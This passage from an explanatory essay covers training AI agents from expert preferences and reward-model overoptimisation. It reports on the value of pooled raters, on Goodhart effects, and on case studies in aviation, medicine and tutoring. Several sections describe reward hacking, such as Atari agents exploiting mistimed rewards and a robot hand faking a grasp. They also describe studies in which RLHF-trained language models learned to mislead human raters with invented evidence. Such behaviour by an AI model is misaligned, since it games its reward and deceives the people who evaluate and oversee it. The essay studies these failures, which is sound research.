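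The hardest problem to detect may be that experts learned their cues from human behaviour but now have to judge a machine's. In human pilots, a smooth approach may be a good sign of planning, because a pilot who has planned poorly has to make hurried corrections. An agent with very fast reactions could fly smoothly while leaving itself no margin for a gust. Even a skilled pilot who relies on smoothness could then misjudge the agent's planning.

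In two recent studies, experts had trouble judging machine-made work, although neither study involved control tasks. In *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), four medicinal chemists each saw 12 pairs of compounds, one proposed by an AI agent and the other a similar real compound. They did no better than chance at telling which was which. When they chose among candidates for a stated purpose, they favoured neither the AI-generated nor the real compounds. This could mean that the AI's proposals were as good as the real compounds, or that the chemists could not see the difference. With 48 answers, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the chemists may also have had a modest ability to tell them apart.

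In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts graded "skills", packages of instructions that AI agents use for medical research. The intraclass correlation of their scores on 74 skills was 0.30, so only about 30% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the skills. The experts put 28 of 75 skills in the same category. They had not seen any graded examples beforehand, so practice might have improved their agreement.

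Kahneman and Klein consider it a mark of real expertise to notice when a situation is abnormal. A pilot, for example, can often tell that a manoeuvre is strange even if she doesn't know whether it is good. If she could flag such clips instead of being forced to choose a preferred clip, researchers would learn which behaviour she can't judge reliably.

### What pooling can fix

Inconsistency is the easiest weakness to repair, even with a single expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality tests to diagnose 861 patients, whose true diagnoses were known, as psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and tested it on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician because it applied the same rules consistently. A reward model could improve on a pilot in the same way, but it would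 still copy any errors in her rules.

Pooling several experts goes further, provided that their mistakes differ. Suppose each pilot is right on 70% of pairs and the majority decides. The table compares a panel whose mistakes are independent with one that shares a bad habit. The second panel's pilots are right 80% of the time on most pairs, but only 30% of the time on the fifth of pairs flown in a crosswind:

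| Pilots on the panel | Independent mistakes | Shared crosswind error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

The shared error limits the second panel to about 80%. A panel of unlimited size does slightly worse than a panel of 11, because a small panel sometimes gets a crosswind pair right by luck.

The Delta examiners' marks follow this pattern. On average, an examiner matched the reference on 79.6% of criteria. A majority vote of all 28 would have matched it on 26 of 29, or 90%. Most examiners disagreed with it on the other three. For instance, only 36% gave the crew credit for following the procedures for a missed approach with one engine out. Another 28 examiners from the same fleet would probably have made the same mistakes. The reference may also have been wrong, since it relied on a few developers' judgement.

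Discarding unclear pairs removes some of the noise, but it can't be relied on to remove shared errors, because raters who make the same error agree with each other. If the researchers had kept only the criteria on which at least 60% of examiners gave the same answer, they would have discarded two that the majority got right and kept all three that it got wrong.

Filtering out flawed molecules did not raise agreement among the chemists either. After the first round, some complained that choosing between two seriously flawed molecules was like choosing between plague and cholera. Choung and colleagues removed such molecules, but kappa fell from 0.40 to 0.32. The filter may not have caused the drop, since the second round also had new pairs and more chemists. But it probably removed some easy choices between a flawed molecule and a sound one, which could have lowered agreement.

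A better way to reduce shared errors is to recruit experts who are likely to make different ones. A panel for landings could include pilots from several air forces, flight-test engineers and undercarriage mechanics, who would all label the landings separately before discussing them. They would also have different ideas of what a good landing is, so some of their disagreement would come from differences in values. A majority vote can override those differences but can't correct them.

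## What happens when a policy is trained hard against imperfect ratings?

Rating errors do more damage once an agent trains on them. The agent searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, which may be high because the behaviour is good or because it is overrated. The harder the agent searches, the more overrated behaviour it finds. Eventually, true performance may fall while the predicted reward keeps rising, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

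### Picking the top-rated policy

Suppose a researcher builds 1,000 landing policies and keeps the one with the highest rating. The policies' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each rating is the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. These ratings are fairly informative, since they put two randomly chosen policies in the right order 75% of the time.

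The best of the 1,000 policies is worth about 3.2 on average. The top-rated policy has a rating of about 4.6 but is worth only about 2.3, so choosing it costs about 0.9 in regret. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula behind this result. When values and errors both average zero, a policy with rating $u$ has an expected true value of

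$$E[v \mid u] = u \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(v)}{\text{Var}(v) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

where $v$ is the true value and $e$ the error. With equal variances, half of any high rating is error. The ratings are right on average across all the policies, but they overstate the chosen one by 2.3 points. Halving the standard deviation of the errors would raise its true value to about 2.9.

Under these assumptions a wider search still helps, because the top-rated policy keeps improving even as its regret grows. This can change if the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve predicts. A rating of 20 could come from a true value of 10 and an error of 10, or from an ordinary policy with an error of 20. The first explanation is more likely with bell curves, but heavy-tailed errors make the second more likely.

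To see the effect, suppose that one policy in 1,000 contains a loophole that raises its rating by anything from 20 points to several thousand. The policy with the largest loophole then comes top, however well it flies. The table gives average true values:

| Policies searched | Best available | Top-rated, bell-curve errors | Top-rated, with rare loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
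| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A search of ten policies rarely finds a loophole. A search of 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a search of 10,000 almost certainly does, so the policy it selects is no better than one picked at random.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this. If rating errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, selecting for ever higher ratings eventually gives no improvement over the starting policy. If the errors instead have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the same selection keeps producing better behaviour. The researchers tested two reward models for language, and the models' scores mostly looked light-tailed. They doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. Their test results also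 may not apply to ratings of flying.

### Frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues observed overoptimisation in their Atari experiments when they froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. People labelled only one run per game, so these reward models apparently came from runs with oracle labels, and human error probably didn't cause the overoptimisation.

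The new agent, trained on a finished reward model, did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, although a fixed target might have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its predicted reward climbed during training while the game score collapsed.

Imprecise timing helps explain this. The reward models matched the score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so they could give credit slightly too early or too late. For example, if a model gives credit just before the explorer picks up a key, the agent can earn more by staying beside the key than by taking it.

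When labelling continued during training, the exploitation didn't last. Once a useless trick became common, it appeared in the clips being compared, and the new labels trained the reward model to stop rewarding it. Scores still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained errors. Christiano and colleagues also report that collecting labels throughout training prevented agents from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

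This remedy works only if the trick appears in the labelled clips. If a fault occurs in one flight in 1,000, a pilot who compares 500 pairs of flights, with no flight repeated, has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

### Faults the rater cannot see

New labels can correct a reward model that predicts raters' preferences wrongly, but they can't correct a mistake that the raters share. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. More labels from the same viewpoint would only reinforce this behavior.

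In the selection example, suppose the reward model and the raters each contribute half the variance of the errors. Enough fresh labels could remove the reward model's share, which would raise the true value of the top-rated policy from 2.3 to 2.6. The raters' own errors would account for the remaining gap to the best available policy, which is worth 3.2.

### How performance rises and falls

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the standard of quality instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained other reward models on 90,000 of those labels, and then optimised a language model against these new reward models. The original reward model scored the language model's answers.

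They optimised using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, much like the choice among 1,000 policies above.

To measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, they used the *KL divergence*. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and grows as the new policy concentrates on behaviour that the old one rarely produced. For best-of-n it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward followed

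$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly errors reduce that improvement. Both can depend on the reward model. The best-of-n gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula based on results with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with $n$ up to 60,000.

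Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. That threshold probably doesn't apply to flying, because the aircraft agents were trained successfully with 250 comparisons, perhaps because their reward models started from 30 well-chosen measurements.

Gao and colleagues think performance falls mainly because the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may overrate answers that are far too long. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

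A test on ordinary data can miss such errors, as with the dives at the runway described earlier. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly but gives its highest score to a worse third output that the starting policy produces only 2% of the time.

Methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods' results, using GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the pattern holds across training methods and model sizes.

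Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the curves depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence that the researchers allow. If $K$ is the smaller term, the policy can't move far enough to use everything in the labels. If $\ln M$ is smaller, moving further brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. When labels are the bottleneck, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

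They tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and training much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. For the smallest model, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and growth proportional to $M$ explained only 57%. The best gain still grew slowly when random errors changed about a third of the labels.

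The theory behind the formula treats the value of each answer as independent of the others, so a label gives no information about answers that nobody has compared. Labels in control tasks can be more informative, because a pilot who prefers a gentler descent in one approach probably prefers it in others. The proof for REGIME relies on this kind of generalisation. Regret could therefore shrink faster in a flying task if the reward model has the right features. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

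### More convincing without being more correct

Training can also make a policy's faults harder for people to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

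For the questions, the researchers trained the language model against either a reward model for that task or a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. Their pilot study had found that people often check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

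They then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Each group judged both versions on 250 problems.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
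| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong. Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. In the first experiment, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. They hadn't become careless, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the post-training outputs.

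After training on imperfect ratings, the language model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, more outputs were correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) argues that much of this effect came from flaws in the training. The reward models for the question task were not given the story, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The language model was given only the beginning of each story, which was not enough to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. Training could therefore still make its answers sound right, but could hardly make them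 more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With only the other changes and no story text, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with people or retest the other two settings. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

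*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The dispute makes the original figures a poor estimate of how often ordinary training misleads people. But the two experiments are still useful to anyone planning to use expert raters, because approval training improved accuracy only when the reward model had the text it needed to check an answer. Pilots who rate landings from video without seeing the sink rate would be closer to the case where that text was missing.

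A pilot's accuracy may also fall during training, as the policy learns to avoid the signs she looks for.

### What the safeguards cost

A common safeguard is to limit how far the policy can move from a starting policy that behaves acceptably, such as one trained to imitate pilots. The training objective subtracts a penalty for distance:

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

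Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy closer to behaviour that the reward model has seen, but it may also prevent the policy from reaching the best behaviour. Suppose the starting policy makes an excellent landing in one flight out of 10,000. Making one every time would require a KL divergence of about 9.2. With a limit of 2, the policy can make such landings in at most about 28% of flights, even if the reward model rates them perfectly.

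In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far, but it did not improve the true reward at any given distance. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

The limit on KL divergence can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, the starting policy might make a strange manoeuvre once in a million flights, and the reward model might overrate it by a million points. Making it once in 1,000 flights would raise the average predicted reward by about 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function would prevent this. However, if many good landings receive the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by improving them.

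Researchers can also train an *ensemble* of reward models and distrust behaviour that the models score differently. Christiano and colleagues averaged their models' predictions, but a more cautious method uses the lowest prediction. Suppose three models score a familiar approach at 8, 8 and 8, and a new one at 6, 9 and 15. The new approach has the higher average, 10, but the familiar one has the higher minimum, so the cautious method chooses it. That choice is better by 2 points if the new approach is really worth 6, but worse by 2 if it is really worth 10.

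Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. Models trained on the same labels can share mistakes. If every pilot overrates a floating touchdown, all the models will probably score it too high, and disagreement between them will not reveal the error.

Fresh labels restrict the policy less, but they take up experts' time. Gao and colleagues estimated their value by assuming that each new round of labels lets the policy move a further stretch with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Splitting the training into $k$ rounds then adds

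$$\beta d \ln k$$

to the final true reward. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four or from four to eight, so each further gain takes twice as many rounds. The extra rounds do nothing about the kind of loss in the bell-curve example, where the policy's rating is partly luck. When the experts run out of time, researchers must either stop training or continue with a frozen reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes adjusting the reward model to the policy's internal states as training proceeds. This may keep it from falling behind the policy, but it can't supply facts that the raters never saw.

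Someone must also choose a setting for each safeguard, such as the strength of the penalty or when to stop training. Without an oracle, pilots can't see where true performance peaks, and their approval may keep rising after performance has started to fall.

Stopping too early is usually safer than going too far. On the best-of-n curve, a policy that stops at half the ideal distance still gets three quarters of the possible gain, while one that goes twice the ideal distance loses all of it. Three quarters of the gain could make a useful autopilot, but the policy would fall well short of even the best result the reward model could support.

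## What has human judgement achieved in tasks without an oracle?

People have used their judgement to teach agents behaviours for which nobody had written a reward function, and to improve agents that already worked fairly well. No result so far shows that an agent trained this way is near-optimal in a complex task, or as good as an expert. In recent projects on surgery, intensive care and tutoring, a program or an AI model supplied the training labels, and experts checked at most a sample.

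### Backflips in under an hour

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on three tasks that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 labels and less than an hour of a person's time. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg, using 800 labels and again less than an hour. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 labels to stay level with the cars around it instead of overtaking them. It did so for a substantial part of each race, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

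The researchers gave all these labels themselves and judged the results by eye. The videos are good evidence that the agents learned what they were taught, because an untrained robot wouldn't do repeated backflips by chance. But the researchers had no other agent for comparison, and the stated goal doesn't specify whether the best backflip would be the highest, the quickest or the softest on landing.

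A program could have scored at least part of each task, for example by counting completed flips or measuring the distance to the nearest car. These tasks lacked an oracle mainly because nobody had written one. Recognising a backflip also takes no special training, so the results provide little evidence about judgements that only an expert can make.

The results are more encouraging about the practical problem of choosing an algorithm's settings without an oracle. Christiano and colleagues reused the settings from their benchmark tasks, and these also worked for the new behaviours.

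### Building houses and following instructions

The BASALT competitions, which began at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, set tasks in the video game Minecraft that are easy to describe but hard to score. Agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall, pen up animals in a village, or build a house in the village's own style. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks but no reward function. Human judges watched pairs of attempts and chose the better one, and the organisers turned these choices into ratings much like those in chess.

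These comparisons decided the ranking, but entrants did not have to train their agents on comparisons. The winning team in 2021 combined learned components with hand-written rules. In 2022 the judges also saw attempts by skilled human players, who stayed well ahead of the best agents. BASALT shows that people can rank agents in open-ended tasks.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson et al., DeepMind, 2022) describes agents that follow people's instructions in a simulated 3D world. The agents first learned by imitating people. Annotators then watched recordings and marked the moments when an agent got closer to its goal or further from it. The researchers fitted a reward model to these marks and used it to train the agents further.

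The trained agents did better on all the researchers' measures, including the judgements of people who interacted with them live. This is sound evidence that the agents improved. The live test matters most, because people gave new instructions and saw how the agent responded, instead of judging more recordings of the kind used in training. The raters were also well placed to judge, because anyone can see whether an agent has put the right toy on the bed, whereas a pilot rating an aircraft's handling has no such plain fact to check.

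### Pleasing one person

Near-optimality is easier to define when the rater is also the person the policy serves. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker and colleagues (2020) asked people wearing a powered lower-body exoskeleton to compare gaits they had just tried. The computer used their answers to choose the next gait and consistently found settings the wearers preferred.

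Wearers can hardly be wrong about which gait feels more comfortable, though they could misjudge which is better for their knees. The gait also had only a few adjustable features, so a wearer can try much of the range. This makes it far easier to check whether a gait is nearly the best for that person than to check whether a way of landing a jet is nearly the best.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, adapted a simulated car to individual users' preferences while it was driving. The car first learned to drive under many known reward functions, which differed in their preferred speed, lane, acceleration and following distance. It was not told which of these suited its current user. It could ask the user to choose between two actions, such as slowing down or moving right to overtake, and it used the answer to update its estimate of the user's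 preferences.

The car asked only when it expected the answer to be worth the interruption. In simplified form, the value of a question is

$$\text{value} = E_{\text{answer}}\left[\max_a E[Q(a) \mid \text{answer}]\right] - \max_a E[Q(a)]$$

where $Q(a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ now and driving well afterwards. Suppose the user is equally likely to be aggressive or cautious. An aggressive user values overtaking at 10 and slowing down at 6, while a cautious one values them at 2 and 8. Without asking, the car should slow down, which is worth 7 on average. If the user's answer is certain to reveal the type, the car can expect 10 or 8, an average of 9, so the question is worth 2 points. If the answer points to the wrong type 10% of the time, the question is worth 1.5. The car asks if the best available question is worth more than a chosen threshold.

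In a study with 22 people, the researchers compared this method with one that asked at random times and one that asked when the car was uncertain. Participants first stated their preferred speed and lane, which gave the researchers a partial check that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the driving:

| Measure | Value of question | Uncertainty | Random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The car drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
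| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |

On the overall rating, the new method was significantly better than asking at random times but not significantly better than asking when uncertain. The results suggest that well-chosen questions improve the driving, but they don't show how close the car came to what each person wanted. The researchers could have tested this by comparing it with a car given the stated preferences from the start.

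Myers and colleagues also needed so few questions because the car could already drive. The answers only had to identify a preference that the researchers had anticipated in training. Pilots could adjust a competent autopilot this way if someone had already written reward functions covering the styles they might want.

### Real robots, programmed raters

Some results that look like human teaching on real robots rest on an oracle. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a method for choosing pairs of clips that people can compare easily. It selects clips in which the robot clearly moves and pairs those that show movement in different directions. A robot arm trained with the method opened a real door in 85% of attempts, closed it in 100%, opened a box in 90% and closed it in 60%, with 20 attempts at each task.

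The labels in the main experiments came from a scripted teacher that read the simulator's reward function, "rather than employing a real human expert". For the real-world tests, the researchers adjusted the simulation to match the real objects, retrained the policies there, and ran the best policy from several training runs on the physical arm without further training. The tests show that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real robot, although success at closing the box fell from 100% to 60%. They don't show whether people find the selected pairs easier to compare, which was the reason for selecting them. A program can also check whether a door is open, so defining success doesn't require expert judgement.

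The surgical robot of Karimi and colleagues is a similar case. Electrocautery uses an electrically heated tool to cut tissue. In the simulated version, the robot had to bring the tool to the point where a flap of tissue was attached. The program that ranked the attempts knew where this point was, and computed the reward at each moment as

$$R = \max_b \frac{1}{\lVert x - b\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $x$ is the position of the tool, $b$ is an attachment point that remains to be cut, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the reward finite. This is a reward for getting close to the target. A surgeon would also care about bleeding and damage to nearby tissue, which the formula leaves out.

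Agents trained on the rankings succeeded in about 80% of attempts at the simulated cutting task, compared with almost 90% for agents trained on the formula itself. On a simpler task with two spheres as targets, the figures were close to 80% and 85%. Reaching 80% on the cutting task took 815 comparisons. A surgeon could supply that many in a few working days, even at a minute or two per pair.

The researchers then tried the policy on real beef muscle. The policy generated 200 possible paths for the tool, and the robot followed the one with the highest predicted reward. After reaching the attachment point, the robot switched to a preprogrammed cutting motion. It succeeded in five of seven trials, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 36% to 92%. In the two failures, the camera's view of the tissue differed from anything in the training data, and the tool stopped just short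 of the target. The policy looks promising for reaching a target, but no surgeon judged the quality of its work.

### Treating sepsis from doctors' notes

In intensive care, experts have already written down their assessments of how treatment went. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they have to keep adjusting the doses of both. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used the records of 25,370 intensive care stays to learn which doses to recommend every four hours.

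Doctors had written a discharge summary for each patient, but they had not compared patients. A language model read the summaries and scored each stay from 1, for a sudden and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. The computer then labelled the stay with the higher score as better. The language model also rated from 0 to 1 how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis. For a pair in which stay $i$ had the higher score, the reward model's loss was

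$$w_{ij}\,\log\left(1 + e^{\,m_{ij} - (R_i - R_j)}\right)$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the predicted returns. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the difference between the two scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2.16, while a pair with scores of 5 and 4 and ratings of 0.5 has a weight of only 0.25. The margin $m_{ij}$ also grows with the difference in scores, so the model has to separate very different outcomes more widely. With a weight of 1 and a margin of 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

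These labels have a weakness that comparisons of jet landings from the same starting point would not have. A patient who arrives with mild sepsis will probably score higher than one with several failing organs, however well doctors treated each of them. The sicker patient will also have received more drugs. The reward model's inputs include how ill each patient was, but it could still attribute some of the harm done by the disease to the drugs. It gave low rewards to high doses in less ill patients, which may be medically right or may partly reflect this error.

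The researchers could not try the policy on patients, so they checked whether patients did worse when the doses doctors gave differed more from those the policy recommended. An increase of one standard deviation in this difference was associated with about 62% higher odds of dying in hospital and 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week. The link with deaths was about as strong as for policies trained on a reward for survival, and the link with recovery was stronger. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

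This evidence doesn't show that following the policy saves lives. Doctors give low doses to patients who are recovering and raise them when patients get worse. A policy that mostly recommends low doses will therefore agree with doctors about the patients who were going to do well anyway. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but this doesn't remove differences that arise later. They also tested a policy that recommended random doses, and agreement with it had only weak and inconsistent links with outcomes. A policy that always recommended the lowest doses would be a stricter test, because agreement with it could be linked to better outcomes even though it had learned nothing.

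Tan and colleagues describe their results as "evidence of clinical alignment rather than policy optimality". The results don't establish that the policy is better than current practice; showing that would require a trial with patients.

### Teaching a tutor

A good mathematics tutor leads students to an answer without giving it away, and no simple formula measures how well a conversation does this. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to tutor this way. It practised on simulated students, and a reward model scored each complete conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, not revealing the answer too early, adapting to the student and emotional support. The reward model had learned from 803,000 annotations, all made by Gemini-3-Pro, a Google language model, rather than by teachers.

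Combining the eight scores required a judgement about their relative importance. For each problem, the tutor held eight conversations with the same simulated student. The computer compared each score with the average for the eight conversations and divided by the spread:

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \frac{r_k(\tau) - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}$$

Here $r_k(\tau)$ is the score of conversation $\tau$ on quality $k$, and training makes conversations with a high $A(\tau)$ more likely. Standardizing each quality's scores stops one with widely varying scores from dominating, but it can penalize a small lapse more than a large one. Suppose four conversations score 0.9 for not revealing the answer and four score 0.1, while seven score 0.9 for emotional support and one scores 0.7. Revealing the answer lowers the first term to −1, but the slight lapse in support lowers the other to −2.6,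 a weighting few teachers would choose.

Two experienced teachers compared conversations by the trained tutor with those of other language models, without knowing which was which. With a tie counted as half a win, the trained tutor won 66% of comparisons with the model it started from, and 83% and 80% with two other systems built for tutoring. But it won only 43% against GPT-5.1 and 41% against Gemini-3-Flash, two general-purpose models that were only instructed to tutor in this style.

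Independent experts therefore judged the tutor better after training than before, a result that most work in professional fields has not shown. The trained tutor was still not the best available, and the teachers did not compare it with a human one. All the students were simulated, so the study can't show whether anyone learned more. Learning can be measured, so researchers could find out by testing real students a few weeks after tutoring.

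Training also exposed a weakness in the reward model. When reinforcement learning began, the average score rose from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but conversations grew from about 7 exchanges to 17. The researchers added a length penalty, which brought conversations back to 7 exchanges while the score stayed high. Excessive length was easy to spot and correct because a program can count exchanges, but it would be harder to detect a tutor that had learned to sound encouraging at the wrong moments.

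### How closely do AI raters match experts?

The sepsis and tutoring projects both used an AI model to label data because there was too much for experts to label, and both checked the model against experts. In the sepsis project, three clinicians scored 150 discharge summaries. The language model agreed with the clinicians almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.910 compared with 0.917, measured by a form of kappa).

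This form of kappa penalises large disagreements more heavily, so confusing a 1 with a 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing a 4 with a 5. Scores of 1 and 2 mean that the patient died and higher scores mean survival, so raters can avoid the worst errors just by reading how the stay ended. Most stays scored 4 or 5, and the high kappa is weaker evidence that raters can tell those two scores apart.

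The clinicians also used the same scoring guide as the model. For instance, the guide ranks a death after a long, irreversible decline above a sudden and possibly avoidable one. The high agreement shows that the model can apply this guide to a summary as a clinician would, but not that clinicians would have chosen the same scale or that a stay with a higher score involved better treatment.

The tutoring project offers a harder test because the teachers compared whole conversations. Two teachers judged 300 pairs separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often different AI raters agreed with the teachers' final verdicts. It groups the pairs by the gap between the scores another AI model gave the two conversations. The group sizes are calculated from the published percentages.

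| AI rater | All 300 pairs | 75 close pairs | 102 medium pairs | 123 clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's reward model | 82.0% | 69.3% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.3% | 68.0% | 71.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.0% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, from which PEARL's was trained | 54.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 59.3% |
| MathTutorBench reward model | 50.7% | 45.3% | 54.9% | 50.4% |
| InnoSpark reward model | 46.0% | 40.0% | 45.1% | 50.4% |

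Two reward models built specifically for tutoring agreed with the teachers no more often than chance, which is about half the time, so building a model for a task doesn't guarantee that its ratings will match experts' judgements. PEARL's reward model agreed with the teachers much more often, but on close pairs it beat GPT-5.1 by only one pair out of 75.

Close pairs matter most late in training. If the teachers' judgements are correct and the reward model's errors are random, the earlier rule for random flips implies that a label with 69.3% accuracy is worth only about 15% as much as a correct one. The errors are probably not random, because a fixed model tends to repeat its mistakes when the same situation recurs. Some of the disagreement may also come from the teachers. Chang and colleagues don't report how often the two teachers agreed before their discussion, so we can't tell how far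 above 69.3% an AI rater could realistically score.

The reward model also gave the finished tutor a slightly higher average score than GPT-5.1, 92.9 against 91.8, but the teachers preferred GPT-5.1. The tutor was likely to score well because it had been trained on that reward model, and a researcher who relied on the scores alone would have wrongly concluded that it was better than GPT-5.1. Other evaluations did support the tutor's improvement over its starting point. A separate AI evaluator measured a gain of 15.1 points, compared with the reward model's 13.3, and the teachers saw an improvement too.

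### When experts supply the labels

Experts have supplied training labels in at least one aviation project. In *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) wanted to generate realistic flight paths for air taxis to help test collision avoidance systems, but there was too little real traffic to learn from. They asked a domain expert to compare pairs of simulated paths, which took only a few minutes of the expert's time. They then fitted a reward function to the answers and used the resulting policy to generate new paths.

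The project shows that an expert's comparisons can produce a usable policy in a task without an oracle. But its aim was to imitate how air taxis would plausibly fly, which is easier than flying as well as possible. An expert who knows what ordinary flights look like can recognise a realistic one without knowing what the best one would be.

The surgical, sepsis, tutoring and aircraft studies did not use experts in this way, and the burden of expert labelling only partly explains why. The two teachers compared 300 pairs of conversations to check the reward model, a third of the number of labels used to train the backflip, and made further comparisons to judge the finished tutor. Conversations take much longer to compare than two-second clips, but the experts were available and willing to do the work. The tutoring project used their judgements only for evaluation, so it can't show whether a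 tutor trained on the teachers' own labels would have beaten GPT-5.1.
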